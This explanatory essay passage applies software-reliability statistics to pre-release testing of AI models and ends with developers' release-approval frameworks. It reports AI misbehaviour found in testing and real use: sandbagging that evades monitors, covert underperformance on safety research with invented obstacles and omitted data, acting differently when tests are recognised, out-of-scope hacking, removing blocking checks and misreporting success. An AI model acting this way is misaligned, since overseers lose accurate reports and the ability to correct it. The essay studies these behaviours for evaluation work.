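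In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If a system has run for t hours without failure, and people have no strong prior opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of running for another t hours. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of running for a billion more without failure is about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other kinds of evidence help, but thought that even a combination fell well short of the most demanding targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

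A flight control program might in fact fail less than once in a billion hours. The argument is that nobody can know this from testing before launch, so an attestation that includes such a figure must rest on something else.

One reply is that many systems don't need such extreme figures. An emergency shutdown system that must work on 999 of every 1,000 occasions needs about 3,000 clean simulated emergencies, which is feasible. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target takes little more than a year. They added that such slow systems usually take longer than a tenth of a second per input to test. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can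 put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he conceded that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. He also warned that developers who merely follow a standard, which probably won't require a number, may miss chances to reduce risk.

Another reply relies on evidence from the design. Engineers can keep a program simple and prove mathematically that it does what its specification requires. This justifies a much stronger Bayesian prior, and may well be stronger evidence than any number of tests a developer could run. But a proof cannot rule out a gap in the specification, like the overlooked caretaker in the lift example.

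Testing redundant programs separately doesn't show how often they will fail together. Suppose one program fails once in 10,000 hours and a second, written by a separate team, fails once in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and testers could check each program separately in a practical amount of time. But if the second program fails in even 1% of the hours when the first does, both fail together once in a million hours, a thousand times as often. Separate teams can easily make the same mistake because they find the same parts of a problem hard. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often the programs fail together, at the rates that matter, would take as much testing as redundancy was supposed to save. They also thought that recent experiments with separately written programs were evidence against independence.

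The last reply is to test the system in real use, starting small. If a chatbot developer gives a new model 1% of a billion daily conversations, one day without failures amounts to ten million failure-free tests from the right operational profile, which no test laboratory could run. The bound on the failure rate falls to 3 in 10 million, or at most 300 failures a day after a full launch. This is probably the best answer for a website or a chatbot whose failures are mostly minor. It is much weaker when a single failure could kill many people, because the first users bear the risk. The developer also has to notice the failures, and some harms become visible only weeks later.

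### When the 3/n bound fails

The bound depends on assumptions that pre-launch tests often violate, and when they do, the true failure rate can be far above 3/n.

The most obvious assumption is that the tests match the operational profile. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users write in a language that the 10,000 test conversations didn't include, and that the chatbot fails in 5% of their conversations. Every test can pass even though the overall failure rate is 0.1%, more than three times the supposed limit. TSB had an extreme form of this problem when it tested only a single data centre.

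A model can stay within bounds throughout one set of tests and still exceed them in another, as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted a second, easier target that was out of bounds. Astra never attacked that target, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked it 55% of the time at maximum reasoning effort. The UK's AI Security Institute then used different simulated hacking exercises, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went beyond its intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. OpenAI had warned in its account of its exercises that a rate of zero did not establish that the model would respect every boundary.

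The bound also assumes that trials are independent. A developer might write 100 test questions and have a program reword each one 100 times. If all the rewordings of a question succeed or fail together, the 10,000 conversations count as only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%. In most real tests the trials are partly dependent, and it is often hard to estimate how many independent trials they are equivalent to.

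The failure rate on randomly chosen inputs is mostly the wrong thing to measure when a system faces attackers. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely stumble on it, but an attacker who finds it once can reuse it every day and post it online. Random testing gives little idea of how hard such a prompt is to find, so evaluators need people who are trying to get past the safeguards.

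If a developer changes a system after testing it, the version that goes live is, strictly speaking, untested. The old results count only if there is a good argument that the change could not have affected them. IBM relied on such an argument when it retested only parts of Queensland's payroll system. A developer that finds one failure in 10,000 tests, fixes it and reports 9,999 clean results is relying on much the same argument.

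A test with no recorded failures may also have had failures that nobody noticed. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Right once and right every time

Running each test once, as is common in ordinary software testing, is also not enough for language models. A conventional program usually gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model's output is partly random, so it may pass a test once and fail it the next time.

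For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four related prompts. The five best of 18 models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, the average for these five fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

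Most of that fall comes from compounding. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score is still more useful for a launch decision, because people rely on these models repeatedly. At the same 97%, a task that needs 20 correct steps would succeed only 54% of the time.

Neither score predicts everyday failure rates. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a wrong answer from a leading model would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A company that planned to use a model only for text would need a different test. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong. Adding such questions is a good way to find faults, but it would make the test even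 less typical of ordinary use.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) applies a similar approach to six established benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning, then sorted a model's knowledge into reliable, brittle (right for some wordings) and absent. An ordinary benchmark uses only one wording of each question, so whether brittle knowledge counts as a success or a failure depends largely on luck.

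### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Repeated sampling can also help testers predict failures they haven't seen. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If a normal test of 1,000 queries gets only refusals, it records 1,000 identical passes, whereas measuring elicitation probabilities shows how likely each query was to produce the unwanted behaviour.

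The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used the following method:

1. Collect a sample of the queries that the model will face, for instance 1,000 attempts to learn how to make chlorine gas.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p. Testers can sample many answers and count the harmful ones, or use the model's own word probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer.
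3. Turn each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for things like record floods, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the scale of the launch. For 100,000 queries, read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

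Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, the chance goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries should then work about one time in 60, although the worst query in the test worked only one time in 10,000.

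The line can also give the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues checked the method by forecasting from small samples and then measuring much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they could lead to a false clearance. The method also predicted fairly well whether different standing instructions would make a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though these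 answers may not match its behavior in real work.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for an acceptance criterion, but it is far more informative than a string of refusals alone. The larger uncertainty is whether the line stays straight at larger scales. The biggest launches in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but a billion queries is a million times the size of a 1,000-query test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but did not check, because that would take millions to billions of queries. They also assumed that queries after launch come from the same mix as those in the test and that attackers do not adapt to the model, so forecasting helps with the problem of scale but not with a mismatched operational profile or a determined attacker.

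### Deployment simulation

The obvious way to match the operational profile is to use real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. They take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, while graders count the known kinds, and the resulting rates are the forecast. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations so the developer can check the forecast.

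Very few readiness attestations include a prediction that anyone can check afterwards, so making one is valuable even when the prediction is poor. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, though their method included an improvement made after the model's release.

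Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The simulation was especially good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among comparable cases where a rate changed by at least half, it was right in 12 of 13, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts.

The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least half. These cases matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

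The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and live software. They calculated that if the two had matched exactly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that one difference was the main cause and have since fixed it.

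Their data also showed how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Changes in what users asked may explain some of this, but OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions.

People outside OpenAI can use a less accurate version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

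Replaying conversations is still subject to the rule of three. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, so a simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but this works only if old conversations can trigger the new failure.

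For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated work in Codex, its coding tool, using 54,218 tasks from its own employees. This is harder than simulating chat because the model runs commands and changes files. Another language model had to generate the commands' results, using a reconstructed copy of the files. A judge model shown a real and a simulated version side by side labeled the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

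The graders flagged 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated on the same tasks, had 73 flagged (0.135%). If the tasks are independent, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although with only 34 flags Astra's true rate could be from about 0.04% to 0.09%. Astra also showed signs of evaluation awareness more often than its predecessor, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The card compares one simulation with another and gives no rate from real use after the release, so it does not show how accurate the forecast was. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because customers use the tool differently.

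Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 clean tasks, the rule of three puts the rate of such actions below about 1 in 18,000. Even if the graders missed nothing and the simulation was perfect, up to about 55 such actions could still occur in every million tasks.

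## Whether tests of an AI model predict its behaviour after release

More trials would narrow these ranges but would not correct for testing the wrong thing. TSB could have repeated its performance test on one data centre a thousand times without finding the fault between its two centres. A mismatch between the test and real use can be harder to spot with an AI model, partly because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

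### Which system the test covered

People use "model" to mean the trained network alone, the product built around it (including its filters, monitors, tools and standing instructions), or sometimes thousands of copies working at once. A good test result for one of these does not carry over to the others.

OpenAI ran many of its safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without the product's safeguards, to see how well the model behaves unaided. Its results suggest that safeguards don't improve behaviour by a steady margin. In one test, models did office work in email, messaging and sales software, where vague instructions and similar-looking files made mistakes easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. The testers then added the instructions that users' agents get by default, which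 list when a model must stop and ask. Sol's rate fell to 8.0%, but Astra's fell only to 3.0%. If the instructions had cut Astra's rate by the same proportion as Sol's, it would have fallen to about 1.4%.

How well tests predict behaviour also depends on how much reasoning the model does. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible, but the safety results don't show how the model behaves at the setting used to measure its capabilities.

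Test results also depend on the kind of attacker being simulated. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own automated prompt injection attacks. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on a version with safeguards switched on, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. The repeated attempts explain part of the difference, since at the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and the tasks.

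Tests of single agents can miss what happens when many of them run together. On the hardest hacking exercises, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs. If a thousand agents worked on such tasks independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 86%. The effect of such contact depends on how other agents respond, which OpenAI tested with a simulated message board full of improper requests. Sol followed the requests in 52% of samples and Astra in none, although Astra still engaged with the board in 27%. OpenAI acknowledges that none of these measurements covers communication between agents working for the same user in the same software, although it had already noticed such communication in internal testing.

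The product can also change while the model stays the same. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI updated its system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Results from short conversations would be little help in predicting how an always-on agent behaves.

### Failed attempts and real inability

A model may fail a test only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Results can depend heavily on the harness, which is the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments, with a specialised harness and 62.7% with the standard one. Many researchers thought the higher score overstated the model's ability. That is a fair objection for customers who will use something like the standard harness, but the higher score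 is the relevant one for a dangerous ability, because someone may build the better harness after release.

If testers fail to get a model to do a dangerous task, their failure is more reassuring the more likely they were to succeed if the model had the ability. Suppose a decision-maker initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has it. If the testers would bring out a real ability 90% of the time, their failure lowers that chance to about 4%. If they would bring it out only 40% of the time, the chance falls to about 20%. Testers can roughly estimate their success rate by trying the same methods on a model known to have the ability.

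Different testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Some of OpenAI's tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them. Differences between the tasks could also explain the results. Either way, a claim that a model cannot do something should rest on the most successful serious attempt, not the average.

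Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be harder to deal with than testers' lack of skill. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. This shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it does so on its own initiative. Still, a low score without an alert from the monitors is no longer enough to show that a model lacks an ability.

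### Measuring evaluation awareness

Most measurements of evaluation awareness rely on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. A second model reads this text and flags passages where the first treats its situation as a test. The method costs little to run, but it misses cases where the first model recognises a test and does not say so in its reasoning.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model told its testers it was being tested or refused to continue in about 13% of cases. Anthropic's researchers also found patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned testing much less often and, in some cases,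 misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing accounted for some but not all of the improvement.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine internal activity in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice, so a passing remark about tests was not enough. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had given little or no indication of how that awareness changed the choices, or by how much. A model could get the same score whether it became more careful or decided that nothing was at stake.

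| Test | Sign of awareness | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra 9.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8% |
| Apollo Research's six scenarios | Written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort; GPT-5.5 27.7% |
| Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity tied to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 43%, Claude Opus 5.5 36% |

The first two rows describe the same model, so awareness evidently depends on the test as well as on the model. Apollo's scenarios test for deception and sabotage, while the coding tasks came from real work by OpenAI's staff. Even so, the rate on the coding tasks was higher than in the original sessions, where it was only 0.76% across a mix of models. More encouragingly, OpenAI found almost identical rates of "metagaming" in the simulation and in real use. This is a broader measure that covers any reasoning about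 feedback or oversight outside the scenario.

All the figures for Astra may be too low, because its chains of thought tend to be shorter than its predecessor's and it has much more control over them. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the style or content of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of passages of a certain length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Transformer made the same point about the measured rates when Astra came out, arguing that a model that puts less into words will also voice less of its awareness.

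According to its system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests, though it more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Mowshowitz argues that similar results mean OpenAI is falling behind, because tests become more misleading as models improve. His conclusion follows if evaluation awareness makes models look better than they are, but it doesn't always have that effect.

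### What awareness does to the results

In the worrying case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a fraction a of trials and misbehaves in a fraction r of all trials, its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing is r/(1 − a). With r at 1% and a at 50%, that rate is 2%, which most decision-makers could accept if they could accept 1%. With a at 95%, it is 20%. If no trial shows misbehaviour, the effective number of trials shrinks by the same factor, because only those in which the model suspected nothing count towards the rule of three.

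Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and found low rates of misbehaviour. In an assessment that OpenAI published, Apollo said it believes these results are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model showed high awareness of being tested and the time was short.

In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra were as prone to falsifying labels as Sol and held back only when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect one in about 99.5% of runs. It voiced such a suspicion in about half of the samples across Apollo's scenarios. So either Astra is much less prone to falsifying labels, or it recognises far more tests than it mentions in its written reasoning. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across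 all tasks, and about 57% fewer after excluding tasks in which either model voiced awareness of being tested. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that Astra didn't voice might.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make bad results less informative. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its scope. The institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. It noted that if Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are notably weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. That is a large assumption, because in earlier security incidents other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before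 they went out of scope.

The most direct comparison of tests with real use found, unexpectedly, that models did worse in the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour at similar moments in real coding sessions. In the test, a warning or a denied-access error blocks a model's work, and the model passes if it doesn't look for a way around the barrier. All six models did worse in the test than in real sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' outputs expressed awareness of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

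The results seemed to depend on what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, they passed 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when they thought it measured resistance to prompt injection. This makes some sense, because a model that mistakes a real warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved the pass rate substantially in opposite directions. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and six models is a small sample.

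An experiment at Anthropic suggests how training could produce such a pattern. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model cheated on graded tasks but, like the normal version, refused to help with a terrorist plot. It complied when the researchers presented the harmful request as a graded task. This model could therefore have passed or failed a safety test depending on whether the test looked like a graded task. Ordinary models have not had such training, so the experiment shows that the pattern is possible but not that it is common.

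Some researchers draw fairly optimistic conclusions from this evidence. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5 was not trying to fool anyone, and that recognising a test may have brought its ethical principles to mind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for identifying the safer of two models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) are more cautious. They write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

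A correct ranking is of limited use for a release decision, because acceptance criteria usually set a level, such as a failure rate below 1%, and the best of six models can still fail to meet it. A developer also cannot simply subtract the usual gap between tests and real use, because the largest gap among these six models was more than three times the smallest.

### Covert underperformance

Models also help to build and run the tests, and they may not do this work as well as they can. OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, dated 4 November 2026, describes how GPT-6 Astra did less than it could on safety research without telling the people who had asked for it.

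OpenAI's staff noticed the problem during ordinary work. Astra added needless preliminary steps, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project to evaluate sabotage by models stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026) dates the discovery to 20 August, two weeks before Astra's release.

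To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. A hidden checklist was used to measure how much of the work Astra had done. Astra completed about 16% of the items when the task looked like capabilities research and about 10% when it looked like safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

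Open refusals explain little of the gap. It was still 5 points without them, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a brief expression of ethical doubt. This suggests that ethical doubt is a likely cause but doesn't prove it, because doubts probably came up more often under the safety framing, and removing those runs leaves two groups of tasks that no longer match.

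OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, because in most of the affected sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. In employees' everyday use, Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, against 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may well be higher, because these count only decisions the model wrote down. The UK's AI Security Institute had not caught the problem either. It looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research in a simulated AI company and found none, but sabotage is more serious than doing a poor job, and the institute may have been looking for a different behaviour.

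People disagree about how sinister this is. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, calls silently sabotaging safety work perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. Marcus Williams of OpenAI offered the simpler explanation that the model finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, similarly thinks that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse but isn't explicit enough to trigger a refusal. Two findings support this milder reading. The gap grew by half when OpenAI told Astra to be careful, and a search of its reasoning found no strategy of hiding its abilities or obstructing research. AI researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help.

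For anyone relying on the resulting evidence, a model's failure to disclose that it held back matters more than why it did so. Suppose a developer asks a model to look for weaknesses in the safeguards of the next release. The model could find 16 but stops at 10 without saying so. The developer then fixes those 10 and reports that the safeguards held up fairly well against a capable attacker. Running the search again may not help, because the same reluctance affects every run, much as TSB's executives all relied on the same memo. The milder explanation, that the model is overcautious, provides little reassurance, because the tasks such a model finds most objectionable include the ones that safety testing most needs.

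In several of the cases IT之家 describes, Astra altered the evidence. It dropped some samples from a safety evaluation. It also left part of the requested data out of an export and decided not to mention this in its summary, so a person who read only the summary would have had no reason to ask about missing data.

One possible defence is to plant known faults and count how many the model finds. If it finds 12 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, it is catching about 60%, so there are probably about 50 real faults in total. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones and the model doesn't recognise them as planted. Another defence is to give part of the work to a person or to a different model, as the OpenAI researcher did by chance. A second model from the same developer may share the first one's reluctance, though Sol did not share Astra's.

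OpenAI has not found the cause of the gap, which grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One of the automated graders at that stage scored covert underperformance relatively favourably, but OpenAI could not establish that it was responsible. Until someone finds the cause, a developer has little reason to assume that the next model will be free of the problem.

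### Making tests more predictive

The simplest improvement is to test what users will get, with the same tools, instructions, safeguards and reasoning settings, and to record all of these with the result. Even small setup mistakes can matter. For example, OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on a health benchmark after the release because it had misconfigured the test. Testing the model without its safeguards is still worthwhile, since safeguards can fail, but those results should be reported separately. If the final version differs from the one that outside evaluators saw, someone has to repeat at least the most important tests.

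Tests should also resemble real work in length and variety. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI described turning failures from real use into new tests. Models that improved on these tests then behaved more safely in production. This result supports a test better than realism alone does, because it links the score to the behaviour the test is meant to predict. Writing some tests after training also helps, because the model cannot have practised on them. OpenAI did this with its warnings test for Astra.

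However, OpenAI warns that one generation of models may take a test environment for real while the next easily recognises it as artificial. Models may also recognise a deployment simulation as artificial when its simulated tools give inconsistent answers. Developers therefore need to measure test awareness again for every model and, as cheema recommends, report its effect on behaviour. One way to measure this effect, used by Hsu and Arnesen, is to change what the model believes about the test and see how much its score changes.

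A fixed set of tests will also miss problems that nobody has thought of. OpenAI now gives auditor agents a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour and lets them change the task after each attempt. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and invented records to replace lost ones. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. It also depends on the auditor models working with full effort.

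The frequency of failures has to be measured in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. In around 2% of them, agents seriously misrepresented their success, for instance by declaring tests converted after deleting one. Severe evasion of monitoring was about as common. Comparing these rates with the much lower 0.063% of tasks that OpenAI flagged in its simulation of Astra means little, because the two studies covered different models and users and set different thresholds for a serious case. A useful comparison needs the same definitions and graders before and after release.

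Monitoring after release also misses some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. For a new model, evidence from use arrives only after the decision to release it. Before then, a developer can offer its record with earlier models, showing for each test how far the score was from behaviour in use. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track this gap. A reader can correct the next score for the gap if it stays roughly constant over several releases, but if it varies as much as it did among Hsu and Arnesen's six models, the score should carry a wide margin of error.

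## How AI developers approve their own releases

Developers have to decide whether to release a model using scores with such wide margins of error. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, makes the final decision. Anthropic published the first framework for such decisions in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research centre.

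### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of model ability that could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a level called High or a more dangerous level called Critical.

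| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
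| AI research | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI puts each new frontier model through automated tests and sets the pass marks in advance. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which uses them and other evidence to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. The group can also ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a second report listing the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains.

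The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a deputy decides and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

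The committee therefore has a real veto, but the reports it can demand come from the leadership whose decision it is reviewing. The Canadian deputy minister who heard about Phoenix only from the executives building it was in the same position. OpenAI does give employees a way to report breaches of the framework, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

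### What OpenAI attests

When OpenAI releases a High model, it attests that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This claim does not cover political persuasion, which OpenAI handles under other policies, or an attack that killed a hundred people, which would fall below the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework also has no general requirement that a model be truthful or pleasant to use.

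OpenAI does not attach a number to "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that the sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The number matters because the possible harm is so large. If a bad release would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, the chief executive should approve a release only with about 99.9% confidence that it is safe. Someone who took "sufficiently" to mean 95% would accept 50 times too much risk without contradicting the published wording.

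The previous version had a somewhat clearer ceiling. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new wording isn't simply a higher ceiling, because the old ratings could take safeguards into account. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests with safeguards switched on. It now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. This is probably a better way to find weak safeguards, but it replaced a rating on a scale with a verbal judgement, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the standard drops.

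Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. This framework counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Many attestations lack such lapse conditions. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report, but it need not do so if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 were close enough together that, at that pace, the exception could apply quite often.

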